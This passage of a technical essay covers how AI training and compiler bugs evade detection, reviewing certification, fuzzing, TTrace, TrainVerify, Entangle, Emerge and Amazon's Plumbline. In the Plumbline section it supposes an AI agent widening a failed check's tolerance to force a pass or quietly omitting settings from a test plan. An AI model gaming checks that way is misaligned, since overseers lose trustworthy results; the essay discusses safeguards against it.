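Roune, who has also worked on AI compilers at Nvidia, Amazon and Facebook, draws a different lesson from the fault and thinks certification does little to reduce the number of bugs. No process will eliminate them all, so the aim is to have as few as possible. Roune considers XLA's test suite the most comprehensive of any AI compiler, and XLA still had this bug.

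The main evidence is a project at a company that Roune doesn't name. Over about two months, Roune rebuilt the testing tools of an AI compiler team. A test that had taken more than 30 lines of code now took three, so engineers wrote more tests. Roune also wrote a fuzzer, a program that generates tests. It could turn one existing test into 20 by making it more complicated in ways that shouldn't change the result. The team's testers then wrote a reference backend, which implements every operation on a CPU.

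A manager told Roune that this work had uncovered more bugs in two weeks than the whole team had found in a year. For a few weeks the team did little except fix them. The team had spent half its time on bugs reported by customers, and afterwards it spent much less. Roune has been through a safety certification and says the process would not have led to any of these changes.

Roune calls certification "more a legal tool than an engineering tool", but concedes that it is "somewhat effective" at finding bugs. Roune describes much of the process as listing the bugs a product might have and documenting a test for each. A team that is bad at imagining bugs therefore has less work to do and gets its certificate more easily.

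Roune also gives advice on running a large test suite quickly. The reference backend is slow, so it should run as rarely as possible. When a chip's output has passed comparison with the reference, the test system can store a 256-bit hash of that output. If the next compiler version produces output with the same hash, the test passes without running the reference again. Most code changes leave most outputs unchanged, so the slow comparison is rarely needed during the day. A full comparison every night catches the few cases where the shortcut gives a false pass.

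Hashes also make numerical tests less likely to fail by chance. If a kernel always adds numbers in the same order, an unchanged test gives an identical output and passes every time. Engineers need a tolerance only when the output changes. To find kernels whose output varies between runs, Roune recommends running the tests twice each night on the same code and treating any difference as a bug.

Such testing takes a lot of hardware. While Google was developing TPUv2, the chips reserved for testing XLA would have ranked among the world's top five supercomputers if the rankings didn't require more precise arithmetic than TPUs perform, and the team still wanted more. According to Roune, many teams waste the hardware they have. A test typically reserves an expensive chip while an ordinary processor prepares the inputs and checks the results, so the chip is busy less than 1% of the time. If each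 test reserved the chip only while the kernel runs, a machine with 30 processor cores might get through about 30 times as many tests.

The nightly determinism check would probably have missed the top-k bug, because a test that uses the same batch size twice can give the same wrong answer twice. The fuzzer would have had a better chance, because it could vary the batch size automatically and check that the top token is not dropped. Adding unrelated requests to a batch should not change the answer to the original one. AI agents have since made fuzzers much easier to write, and SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* reports 40 programs that an NVIDIA compiler got wrong, all found in three days.

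Roune thinks an XLA tool called the Isolator would probably have diagnosed the bug immediately. The tool splits a model into single operations, or groups that the compiler has merged, and compares each one's results with the reference backend's. That seems plausible, since Anthropic reproduced the bug in a small program. But the bug was sensitive to its surroundings, so it could have vanished once isolated. Engineers normally use the Isolator after they know a model is giving wrong results, so it would have shortened the incident rather than prevented it.

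Roune's account is one engineer's recollection, without published bug counts, and the praise for XLA comes from someone who helped build it. The case for tests that take little effort is still convincing, because it's easy to see how each practice would reduce bugs. The case against certification is weaker. As part of qualification, Ferrocene's developers run the whole test suite before accepting any change, as Roune recommends. A certification process may not lead a team to invent a fuzzer, but the team can still use one to produce evidence for certification.

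### What certification adds to good testing

Certification adds an independent judgement, which Roune's experience suggests is necessary. Roune says that only a good engineer who knows the feature and reads its tests closely can tell whether it is well tested. Managers often can't, so an engineer who tests carefully and takes longer may look worse than a colleague who doesn't. Roune advises companies that buy AI hardware to ask the vendor about testing, but admits that they may find the answer hard to evaluate. A competent outside assessor with no stake in the release date could evaluate it for them. An assessor who only checks that the documents exist would be no more able than those managers to tell whether the testing is good.

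InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a public comment on Anthropic's postmortem that raises the kind of issue an assessor might ask about. Mike Hearn pointed out that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its results. Such a test can't fail, so it can't catch the bug if it returns. Hearn also criticised Anthropic for planning more evaluations of the model's answers instead of unit tests. The published code may not represent Anthropic's whole test suite, but an assessor could have asked to see the rest.

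Traceability, the recorded links between requirements, tests and code, could have helped in two places. With a written requirement that top-k must never lose the largest value, an assessor would have seen that no test was linked to it. Engineers would also have recorded the problem that the December workaround solved and the conditions for removing it. That record might not have been enough, because it would have described the precision mismatch, which the new code did fix. It would have prevented the fault only if it had also required engineers to test everything the workaround affected.

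The remaining benefit is the duty to record known problems. NVIDIA's release notes for car software list each known problem with its effect on customers, a workaround and the plan for a fix. One entry concerns top-k selection in some object-detection models, where small numerical differences between closely ranked candidates can change which ones the software selects, although the highest-ranked detections remain accurate. A carmaker can then decide whether its product depends on the lower-ranked detections.

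Anthropic couldn't have learned about the compiler bug from a register like this, because nobody seems to have known about it before August 2025. The register could have documented how the default precision option affects token selection. Anthropic had worked around the resulting problem the previous December but didn't identify this cause until August. Once Anthropic had found the compiler bug, other users of approximate top-k on TPUs would also have learned about it from the register. Without such a duty, they had to rely on Anthropic's decision to publish, and Anthropic says it doesn't typically share this much technical detail about its infrastructure.

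## TrainVerify and TTrace: checking the parallel program instead of the tool

A developer who can't qualify a tool can instead check each program it produces, since a reliable check on the output lowers the need for qualification. In AI training, an engineer describes a model as if it will run on one chip, and a framework turns that description into a parallel program for thousands of chips. Both versions should compute the same thing. The tool TTrace tests this by comparing numbers from the two versions, and the tool TrainVerify proves it with algebra.

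Silent bugs are common at this step. For *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) searched the public records of three training frameworks and found 79 bugs in how the frameworks divided work among chips. In one, the software scaled the loss by the wrong factor, and developers and users discussed the problem for months before they found the cause.

The usual checks are weak. *AdNanny* (2026) describes an advertising model based on DeepSeek-R1. Its developers compared their training software with a public reference implementation, and the two versions scored 86.62% and 87.26% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The scores differed by about one problem, so the team concluded that the versions were functionally equivalent. But a benchmark score can't reveal a wrong gradient, because the model doesn't calculate gradients when it answers questions. To check training itself, the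 team relied mainly on loss curves and the final score on one internal task.

### A matrix product on two chips

To see what can go wrong, let *A* be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top-left entry of their product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19.

To split the work, chip 0 takes the first column of *A* and the first row of *B*, and chip 1 takes the rest. For the top-left entry, chip 0 gets 1 × 5 = 5 and chip 1 gets 2 × 7 = 14. The chips then perform an all-reduce, which adds up the partial results and gives every chip the total.

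| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Product on a single chip | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |
| Partial product on chip 0 | 5, 6 | 15, 18 |
| Partial product on chip 1 | 14, 16 | 28, 32 |
| Both chips after one all-reduce | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |
| Both chips after a second all-reduce | 38, 44 | 86, 100 |

If the program mistakenly performs the all-reduce twice, each chip contributes the complete total the second time. The result is then twice as large as it should be with two chips, and 64 times as large with 64. The program doesn't crash, because the matrix still has the right shape.

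The mistake may not show up in the loss either. Training often calculates gradients this way, with each chip handling part of the data. Adam, a common training method, divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so a gradient that is always doubled produces almost the same update. The bug could still do harm through gradient clipping, a safeguard that shrinks an update when the gradients are too large, because doubled gradients would trigger clipping when the correct ones would not.

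### How TTrace compares two runs

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used framework for training on many GPUs. The tool runs one training step with the parallel program and the same step with a reference program on a single GPU, using identical weights and data. It records the tensors (arrays of numbers) that enter and leave each part of the model, along with the gradients and the updated weights.

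In the parallel run, a tensor may be split across several GPUs, and each GPU may number its layers from zero. The engineer therefore adds short annotations describing how the program divides each tensor. TTrace uses them to reassemble the pieces, checks for gaps and overlaps, and matches each complete tensor with its counterpart in the reference. It also reports an error if copies that should be identical differ between GPUs. This check would expose a forgotten all-reduce in the example, because chip 0 would have 5 where chip 1 had 14.

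To set how large a difference to allow, TTrace runs the reference a second time with tiny random changes to the input, each about as large as a single rounding error. The differences between the two reference runs show how far rounding errors grow by each point in the model. TTrace bases each tensor's tolerance on these differences instead of using one percentage for the whole model.

The method works only if layers don't amplify small errors much. If each layer made an error 10% larger, 100 layers would multiply it by nearly 14,000, and rounding would hide almost any bug. Jiang and colleagues prove that a transformer layer with fresh random weights amplifies a small change by a factor of at most about 1 + *c*/√*d*, where *d* is the layer's width and *c* is a constant. If *c* is 1 and the width is 10,000, the factor is 1.01, and 100 layers multiply the error by only 2.7. In experiments with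 up to 128 layers, rounding errors stayed within a small multiple of a single rounding error. The proof covers only a model at the start of training, so a team checking a mid-run change should measure the tolerances again with the current weights.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 11 known silent bugs in Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library, and TTrace detected all of them. It also found three new bugs when the researchers tried different ways of dividing the work in the latest releases. NVIDIA confirmed all three and had fixed two by the time of the paper. Of the 14 bugs, eight were wrong calculations, four involved communication between the wrong chips or in the wrong pattern, and two were missing communication steps.

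One bug made the program look up the wrong numbers for some words when it divided the vocabulary among GPUs. The loss curve took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to drift 3% from the reference. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds, after one step. The error was largest in the first few layers and shrank as it passed through correct ones, so checking only the final output would have been less sensitive. To locate such a bug, TTrace can give each part of the model the same input in the parallel run and the reference run, so that an error in one part doesn't spread to the next.

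These results show that TTrace catches large errors. In the two cases that Jiang and colleagues plotted, the bug caused errors about 100 times the rounding error, or tens of percent in the 16-bit format bf16. A kernel that made every gradient 1% too small would cause an error only one to three times the rounding error, which could fall within the tolerance.

The reference also has to fit on one GPU, or at least in the memory of one machine, so the tests used small models on eight GPUs. Such tests would miss a bug that appears only when thousands of chips divide the work, or one as rare as the bug in torch.sum.

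### How TrainVerify proves a plan correct

TrainVerify can check an execution plan for thousands of chips without running it. The plan is a graph of every calculation and communication step in one round of training, including the gradients. TrainVerify's specification is the single-chip model, which Lu and colleagues call the logical model. The plan is correct if it gives the same result as the logical model for every possible input.

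To prove this, TrainVerify replaces the numbers with symbols. The top-left entry in the example becomes *a*₁₁*b*₁₁ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₁. After one all-reduce, the parallel plan gives the same expression. After two, it gives 2*a*₁₁*b*₁₁ + 2*a*₁₂*b*₂₁. TrainVerify then uses Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, to look for an input where the expressions differ. Setting every symbol to 1 gives 2 and 4, so the plan with two all-reduces is wrong. If Z3 proves that no such input exists, the expressions are equal for all inputs, which testing alone could not establish.

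The expressions for a complete model would be far too long for Z3, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into matching stages. It cuts at tensors in the logical model whose corresponding pieces in the parallel plan are known. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs match and proves that the outputs match. It accepts the plan only if every stage passes, which means the whole plan is correct. Since no stage has to wait for the previous one's result, TrainVerify can check them at the same time.

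A single stage may still contain millions of numbers, so TrainVerify also shrinks the tensors. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula, applied to a different row and column. The positions the formula uses change regularly from one entry to the next, so checking the first two positions along each dimension determines the pattern for the rest. Lu and colleagues prove that, for operations of this kind, equivalence at the small size implies equivalence at full size. The small matrices must still be large enough to divide among the chips and to give each sum at least two terms, so that there is an addition to check. Operations that don't fit the pattern, such as top-k, need separate treatment.

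This shortcut is valid for the mathematics but not for compiled code, which may go wrong only at certain sizes, as in Anthropic's top-k fault.

Lu and colleagues checked plans for six models on one server with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory.

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
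| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

They also recreated 14 real bugs from the three frameworks in plans for the smallest Llama model. TrainVerify rejected all 14 plans, each within a minute. It also exposed new errors in nnScaler, the Microsoft framework that TrainVerify is built on. In one, nnScaler could divide a long text among chips without dividing the matching position information, so the model would treat every piece as the start of a text. This bug is silent because every piece looks valid on its own.

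The DeepSeek-V3 result needs a qualification because developers of such models sometimes restrict which machines a piece of input can go to. This reduces communication between machines but slightly changes the mathematics. TrainVerify lets the user replace such deliberate approximations with the exact version before the check. The proof then covers only the rest of the plan, so engineers have to justify the approximations another way.

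### What the two checks leave open

TrainVerify covers the full-scale plan, while TTrace runs the actual program at a small scale. They therefore miss different faults.

| Source of error | TTrace | TrainVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Division of work among chips | Detects errors above the tolerance, in the setup tested | Rules out errors in the plan checked |
| Kernels | Detects an error only if the reference doesn't share it | Not covered |
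| Compiler below the plan | Detects an error only if the reference doesn't share it | Not covered |
| Rounding | Estimates its normal size | Ignores it and assumes exact numbers |
| Hardware | Could notice a fault during the test step | Not covered |
| Error in the reference | Not covered | Not covered |

TrainVerify assumes exact arithmetic, so it raises no false alarms over rounding but also misses bugs caused by rounding. It would have passed the 16-bit gradient sums in the unconfirmed story about GPT-4, because the additions were mathematically correct. TTrace could have caught the problem only if the reference used a more precise format and the test added enough numbers for the total to stop changing.

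Kernels are a larger gap. TTrace's reference normally uses the same kernel library as the parallel program, so a faulty kernel can give the same wrong answer in both. TrainVerify represents a kernel only by the formula it should compute. Neither tool would likely have found Anthropic's compiler bug, in which the compiler generated wrong code from a correct plan.

Timing can also break a correct plan. *Directed Neuro-Symbolic Stochastic Execution for Verification of Distributed Parallel AI Programs* (Koorma, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two workers that each add 1 to a shared counter. If both read the old value before either writes the new one, one of the additions is lost. The paper's testing tool uses a language model to pick the orders of events most likely to cause errors. It found 73 timing bugs in five benchmark programs, compared with 25 for the best alternative.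 A check on the flow of data doesn't cover these bugs, because the mistake is in when the steps happen.

The most awkward gap is an error in the reference, because both checks would pass a parallel program that reproduced it. Such an error is more likely than it sounds, because in Lu and colleagues' experiments nnScaler produced both the parallel plan and the single-chip plan. If it misread the engineer's code, the mistake would appear in both. A reference written independently of the framework would be less likely to share the mistake.

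### Newer checkers

TrainVerify needs a framework that produces a complete graph of the plan, and it doesn't work directly with Megatron-LM, where engineers write much of the parallel code by hand. *It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding et al., 2026) describes a checker that accepts graphs from several frameworks, including Megatron-LM and the serving engine vLLM. Researchers at New York University and ByteDance developed it after ByteDance engineers introduced several bugs while dividing a new model among GPUs.

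The checker, Entangle, looks for a formula that rebuilds each original result from the parallel results using only rearrangement and addition, so the two sets of results don't have to be equal. It goes through the model one operation at a time and applies rules of algebra, such as the rule that a matrix product equals the sum of its partial products. If it succeeds, it returns the formula as a certificate that engineers can inspect. If it fails, it reports which operation it failed on.

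In the two-chip example, Entangle would reject the doubled result because no rearrangement or addition can turn 38 back into 19. ByteDance had a similar bug. Its software summed a secondary loss across chips without first dividing by the number of chips, so that loss was too large by that factor.

A forgotten all-reduce is harder for Entangle to catch, because adding the partial products still gives the right answer. In the two-chip example, the check would pass unless the engineer stated that each chip should already have the complete product. Four of the nine bugs that Wang and colleagues studied were missing sums, and Entangle needed such a statement for three of those four.

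Entangle takes between 10 seconds and about four minutes, partly because it checks less. Its tests covered at most eight layers, split across up to eight chips, and for most models they left out the gradient calculation. They also excluded two common ways of dividing the work, giving each chip different data and giving each chip different layers, because the software that extracts the graph couldn't handle them. Wang and colleagues argue that one layer is usually enough, since the layers are alike, and that two chips reveal most bugs. TrainVerify doesn't make that assumption, which is one reason it takes hours. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) shows that a full-size check can also be fast. Its tool, Scalify, verified the largest Llama 3.1 model within minutes and found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's production frameworks.

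Entangle also assumes that engineers have optimised both versions in the same way, so it can't compare a plain reference with a heavily optimised serving engine, which may merge a dozen operations into one kernel. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents a tool for this case called Emerge. It runs the same model in vLLM and in Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular library of reference implementations, and looks for places where the numbers match. It then proposes a general rule that would explain each match, proves the rule with a solver if it can, and otherwise tests it on random inputs.

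Emerge found 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new problems that developers later confirmed. It partly closes the kernel gap because it can compare a merged kernel with the separate operations it replaces. But it checks those kernels with random tests, which are weaker than a proof because they can miss rare inputs. By default, Emerge also treats numbers within 1% of each other as a possible match, so small errors may go undetected.

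### Keeping up with the changes

None of these checks needs a configuration freeze. The evidence applies to one version of one program, but a computer can regenerate it after every change. TTrace is fast enough to run on each proposed change, just as Ferrocene's developers run their test suite on each one.

TrainVerify is slower but still practical. If a laboratory ran an eight-hour verification after each of PyTorch's roughly 53 daily changes, it would need 18 servers running continuously, a small expense compared with the cost of thousands of GPUs. The laboratory could also check much less often, because most changes to a framework don't affect how a particular model divides its work.

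Verification could also fit the way ByteDance edits its training runs. Non-urgent changes already wait for a restart, and the proof could run in the meantime. Engineers could install an urgent fix immediately, verify it while training continues, and return to an earlier checkpoint if the proof fails. The check has to run alongside training because stopping for nine hours at each of the 31 hot updates in the mixture-of-experts run would add up to nearly 12 days of delay in a one-month run.

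TrainVerify needs a symbolic definition of each kind of operation, so new kinds add work. Lu and colleagues spent 32 hours writing 40 definitions, or about 48 minutes each. At that rate, one person would need roughly six months to cover the 1,239 operations that PyTorch can divide among chips. A laboratory would need definitions only for the operations in its own models, but the newest and least tested operations would often lack one.

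### Trusting the checker

If a laboratory relies on a check instead of qualifying its framework, it has to trust the checker. That is easier than qualifying the framework, because a checker can miss an error but can't put one into the model. Under aviation's rules, it would fall at TQL-4 or TQL-5, the two least demanding levels. But Bagnara warns that the demands rise when a team uses a checker's results to justify skipping other work, as the laboratory would here.

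A checker is also much smaller than the training stack, which Lu and colleagues put at millions of lines of code. TrainVerify has 6,000 lines and TTrace about 3,000. But TrainVerify's result also depends on Z3, the definitions of the operations and the software that extracts the graphs. If the extracted graph doesn't match the program that runs on the chips, the proof doesn't apply to that program. Entangle similarly depends on its rules of algebra, and one false rule could let it approve a faulty plan. Running TTrace as well would reduce this risk, because it examines numbers from the real program.

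The best test of a checker is whether it finds known bugs. TrainVerify caught 14 out of 14, but that is a small sample. Even if those bugs had been chosen at random, the result would be consistent with a checker that misses almost one bug in five. A laboratory could build a larger collection from its own past bugs and public reports, add deliberate mistakes such as the doubled all-reduce, and test the checker on all of them whenever the checker changes.

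A freeze could also be useful here. A laboratory could keep one version of the checker for months while its framework changes every day. Defining a new operation would change the checker only slightly, so a delta qualification could focus on that definition, which a second engineer could review in an afternoon.

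## Amazon's Plumbline: independent references for each new model

Amazon already keeps its checker fixed while the training software changes. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that Amazon runs on newly released open models before its teams train them. Each release of the system fixes the checks and the rules for passing them, and Amazon repeats those checks on every new combination of model, training framework and underlying libraries. This approach falls between full qualification, which would also freeze the framework, and ordinary testing, in which the people who write the code often decide what counts as a pass.

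### Where the references come from

One of Plumbline's two main rules is that no reference may come from the code under test. TrainVerify compares two versions of a training program, as does Jiang and colleagues' TTrace, and both versions can contain the same mistake. Wen and colleagues point out that this is a particular risk when a framework has just added a new model, because all the framework's settings then share the new model code. Plumbline instead takes its references from sources such as the files the model's developer published, the dependency versions the framework declares, or a separate calculation.

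The other rule is that each release of Plumbline fixes the criteria for passing and failing, so nobody can loosen a tolerance because an important model failed. If a check can't complete its comparison, Plumbline reports the result as inconclusive, never as a pass.

How much an independent reference can reveal depends on what it shares with the code under test. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) fine-tuned a small language model with two training stacks that share no code, PyTorch and one they wrote from scratch. The comparison exposed 17 faults. Fixing two arithmetic faults changed the loss on unseen text by 0.0003. A third fault was that the training conversations were in a generic format instead of the one the model had already learned. Fixing it changed the loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much. Several of the faults were in the new stack, so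 the count doesn't measure PyTorch's quality.

Tran and Dang also controlled their stack from six programming languages. All six used the same kernels, so they provided only one test of the arithmetic. But four faults appeared only in languages that handle memory or threads differently from the first two. Go, for example, moved a calculation halfway through to another thread that lacked a necessary setting.

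Plumbline's independence also has limits. Its reference for a model's arithmetic is usually the implementation in Hugging Face's Transformers library. That code shares no kernels with the framework and doesn't divide the work among chips. But if a framework runs the Hugging Face model code itself, a bug in that code affects both the framework and the reference, so the check can't find it.

### What the checks compare

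| Check | Reference | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Software image | Versions the framework declares | Every version matches |
| Communication | Result calculated from a formula | Every GPU has the exact result |
| Data | Official conversation format and tokenizer | Every token and training label matches |
| Building and loading | Official configuration and weights | Everything matches exactly |
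| Saving and resuming | State at the time of saving | Every bit matches on every GPU |
| Export and serving | Original weights in the same serving engine | Weights match bit for bit, and the servers behave alike |
| Optimizer step | Recalculation in higher precision | Results agree within rounding error |
| One training step | The model's own implementation | Error is within four times the noise floor |
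| Whole run | Published training recipe | The run follows the recipe and stays stable |

Most of these checks need no tolerance, because most stages have only one correct output. The data check runs every example through the framework's data pipeline on an ordinary processor. It compares the tokens and the labels that determine which tokens the model learns to produce.

Before loading a model, Plumbline fills every weight with NaN, the code for an invalid number, so any weight the loader skips is easy to spot. Before testing an export, it trains the model for one step with a learning rate of zero. This runs the usual training code without changing the weights, so the exported weights must equal the originals.

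The optimizer-step check recalculates the loss in 32-bit arithmetic and the weight update in 64-bit arithmetic. It must allow small differences from rounding, and this tolerance could hide a fault. Plumbline therefore plants a fault in a copy of the input each time, and the check passes only if it detects that fault.

The whole-run checks test for failures that appear only after many steps or in the full model. Amazon first runs the published recipe on a small data set. It then trains for 100 steps on each of three kinds of data: general chat, long reasoning and questions about long documents.

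### The tolerance for a training step

The single-step check has to allow for rounding, because the framework and the reference do the same mathematics in different ways. To keep the test small, Plumbline uses only the model's first layers, with their real weights, and includes enough of them to cover every layer type. The framework trains these layers for one step on GPUs. The reference does the same on a CPU in 32-bit arithmetic, handling each document separately. Plumbline repeats the test for the settings the framework's documentation lists as supported, usually changing one at a time.

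It then compares the gradients for each group of weights, such as the attention weights or the experts. If *g* is the framework's gradient and *r* is the reference gradient, the relative error is

*s* = ‖*g* − *r*‖ / ‖*r*‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If *r* is (3, 4) and *g* is (3, 4.1), the difference has length 0.1 and *r* has length 5, so *s* is 0.02, or 2%.

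Plumbline measures two noise floors with the same formula. *F*₁ is the difference between two runs of the unchanged recipe. *F*₂ is the difference between the reference in bf16 and the reference in 32 bits. A group of weights fails if

*s* > 4 × max(*F*₁, *F*₂)

Wen and colleagues tested this bound with three models on three frameworks. Where no defect was known, the unchanged recipe's error was at most 3.44 times the larger floor. In the steps that failed because of a known defect, the error was at least 4.35 times the floor.

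The margin is narrow. A sound run would fail if its error were 16% larger than the largest measured in sound runs, and the weakest defect would have passed if its error had been 8% smaller. The 16% figure covers only the unchanged recipe, so other settings may produce more noise and more false alarms.

The 4.35 figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes only defects that failed the check, and any that fail must be above 4. It can't show how many defects fell below that bound and passed. Amazon could find out by planting faults of different sizes in sound code and recording which ones the check catches.

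Small systematic errors are the most likely to pass the check. If the larger noise floor is 1%, the check accepts errors of up to 4%. A kernel that made every gradient 1% too small would pass easily, and the error would recur at every step of the run.

Some engineers avoid tolerances for this reason. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a debugging tool at ByteDance that looks for the first operation where two training runs differ by even one bit. They argue that no single tolerance suits every part of a model, and that a loose one hides small bugs. In one run on about a thousand GPUs, a timing bug in a kernel corrupted a few rows of a table when rare combinations of tokens appeared. An alert went off after more than 3,000 steps, and experts then spent five days on experiments without finding the cause. When the bug first took effect, the loss differed from a correct run's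 by only 0.00001, which a check with a tolerance would probably have ignored.

OpGuard gains this precision by using a less independent reference, another training run that is often on the same framework. For a new model, both runs may contain the same mistake. An independent implementation usually rounds differently, so its results won't match bit for bit. A laboratory would need both an independent reference to establish that a new model's code is right and exact comparisons to detect later changes to it.

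### What Amazon found

In September and October 2026, Amazon ran Plumbline on 13 combinations of five models and three frameworks. It found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Wen and colleagues count a cause once for each framework it affects, so there may be fewer than 61 distinct causes. The table shows how Amazon first found each problem.

| Problem | Comparison with a reference | Reading code | Whole run | Total | Silent |
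|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tokens or training labels | 11 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| Layers fail under certain settings | 9 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Failure at certain text lengths | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Lost or wrong weight updates | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong state after resuming | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Damage in format conversion | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Multi-machine job hangs or won't start | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
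| Total | 36 | 4 | 21 | 61 | 32 |

Comparison with a reference was the first method to reveal 29 of the 32 silent problems. Whole runs were the first to reveal only one of them, although they did reveal 20 problems that weren't silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the whole-run checks, so a team that relied on a stable run and a falling loss would have accepted those runs.

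The largest group of silent problems was unrelated to arithmetic, which fits Tran and Dang's result. For GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, the training labels left out the token that ends a reply, so the model wasn't learning when to stop. A correct list of tokens is enough to detect such a fault, without any numerical tolerance.

Other silent problems were numerical but still easy to check. In one setup, the software stored the weights in bf16 and updated them with a learning rate of 0.000005. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of about 0.000005 is lost to rounding. Of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step, 92% stayed the same, yet the loss looked normal.

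In 27 of the 61 cases, the cause was in a dependency of the framework, usually Megatron-LM or the "bridges", the software that implements new models for it and converts their weights. Qualifying only the framework's own code would have left out 44% of the problems. A freeze could even have preserved some of them, because the frozen version of a dependency can lack a fix its developers have already made.

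Of the 61 problems, 28 (which may include some of those 27) were in features specific to the new models, such as unusual attention layers or weight formats. Evidence from earlier models would have been little help with these 28.

### The transposed experts in gpt-oss

One of the silent problems affected gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts. Each expert ends with a matrix called a down projection, which converts the expert's result to the size used by the rest of the model. When the framework Miles loaded OpenAI's compressed weights, it transposed this matrix in every expert, swapping its rows and columns.

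Software often catches this mistake because the transposed matrix has the wrong shape. But gpt-oss's down projections are square, so transposing them doesn't change their shape. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.gpt_oss.gpt_oss_bridge*, the documentation for one converter, warns of this danger. Uncompressed copies of the model store the matrix the other way round from compressed ones, so the converter has to transpose only one kind. A mistake here produces no error message.

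The faulty model started training with a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 for a correct load. A loss of 1.48 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 23%. At 17.08, the probability was about one in 26 million. Giving equal probability to each of the model's roughly 200,000 tokens would produce a loss of about 12.2, so the faulty model did worse than random guessing.

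Even so, the loss fell during training, and the run passed the whole-run checks because they test whether training is stable, not how high the loss is. Amazon's AI agent found the mistake while reading the conversion code, and the single-step check confirmed it.

A simpler check would also have caught it. Tran and Dang recommend running the untrained model through both implementations and comparing the losses, which takes minutes. Both of their stacks gave a loss of 3.672389. A difference between 1.48 and 17.08 would have been obvious, so Plumbline would benefit from a rule about the starting loss.

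An export check can miss this kind of fault. If the loader transposes a matrix and the exporter transposes it back, the exported weights match the originals exactly, even though the model trained with the transposed matrix. An exact match is good evidence that the two conversions reverse each other, but not that either one is correct.

### The eightfold gradient in DeepSeek-V4-Flash

Another silent problem appeared in DeepSeek-V4-Flash when eight GPUs shared the work of each layer. It affected the query-normalization weights, a small set that rescales some of the numbers inside an attention layer. The software all-reduced their gradient twice, as in the two-chip example, so with eight GPUs the gradient was eight times too large.

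The fault disappears on a single GPU, because there is nothing to add up. It also doesn't affect the other weights' gradients, so the loss keeps falling. A test therefore has to divide the work the same way as the planned run and check the gradients.

For these weights alone, an eightfold gradient gives *s* = 7, or 700%, far above any plausible noise floor. But Plumbline calculates *s* for a whole group of weights, which can dilute the error. Suppose the query-normalization gradient had 1% of the length of the gradient for all the attention weights. The error for the group would then be about 7%, and the check would miss it if the noise floor were above 1.75%. Smaller groups would make the check more sensitive to such faults, but would require more comparisons and so create more chances of a false alarm.

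### What the AI agent decides

An AI agent carries out most of a Plumbline run. It reads the documentation for the new model and the framework, chooses which settings to test and in what order, starts the jobs, and looks for the cause of any failure. A human reviewer approves the plan and decides on critical changes, such as a fix that would alter what a check tests. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and the human reviewer confirms it.

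The agent can't change the rules for passing. Otherwise, an agent told to get a model working might widen a failed check's tolerance to make it pass. The agent can propose a new check after finding a problem, but the check takes effect only if the human reviewer accepts it for the next release of Plumbline. That release applies its rules to the stored records of earlier tests, so Amazon can see whether an old result would still pass.

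The agent can still influence the outcome by leaving a setting out of the plan. The human reviewer is the main protection against this, but Wen and colleagues say Amazon is moving towards full automation. If an agent eventually both proposed and approved new checks, the separation between running a test and judging it would be much weaker.

The arrangement does make diagnosis quick. In one case, a run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight machines ran out of memory and stopped. The single-step check, using longer texts than the original recipe, reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes. The agent then found the responsible operation in the code. Locating the cause took one check and the equivalent of about half an hour on a single machine.

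### Limits for a frontier developer

Plumbline can only check code for which it has a trusted reference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no Hugging Face implementation when Amazon tested it, so the single-step check gave no result for its layers. Wen and colleagues consider two substitutes. The model's published code for generating answers would cover only half of a training step, because it doesn't calculate gradients. Comparing each setting with the framework's unchanged recipe would cover gradients, but both would use the code being tested.

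This problem is worse for a company that trains its own frontier models. Amazon can compare a framework with files that another company published, but no other company has published files for a model that a frontier developer is still designing. The developer would have to write a simple reference itself, preferably with engineers who hadn't worked on the fast version. Both groups of engineers could still misread the design document in the same way. Tran and Dang cite a 1986 experiment in which programmers who worked separately made some of the same mistakes.

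The checks also leave gaps between the small tests and the whole runs. A test that runs a single step on the first few layers can't reveal an error that builds up over many steps or through the full depth of the model. The whole-run checks use the full model, but only one silent problem was first caught this way. Plumbline records how each run compares with an earlier accepted one, but doesn't yet use that comparison to pass or fail the run.

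Scale is another limit. The largest setup Amazon validated had 128 GPUs across 16 machines. ByteDance's two production runs used 75 times as many GPUs, and some faults appear only at that scale.

### Compared with a qualification file

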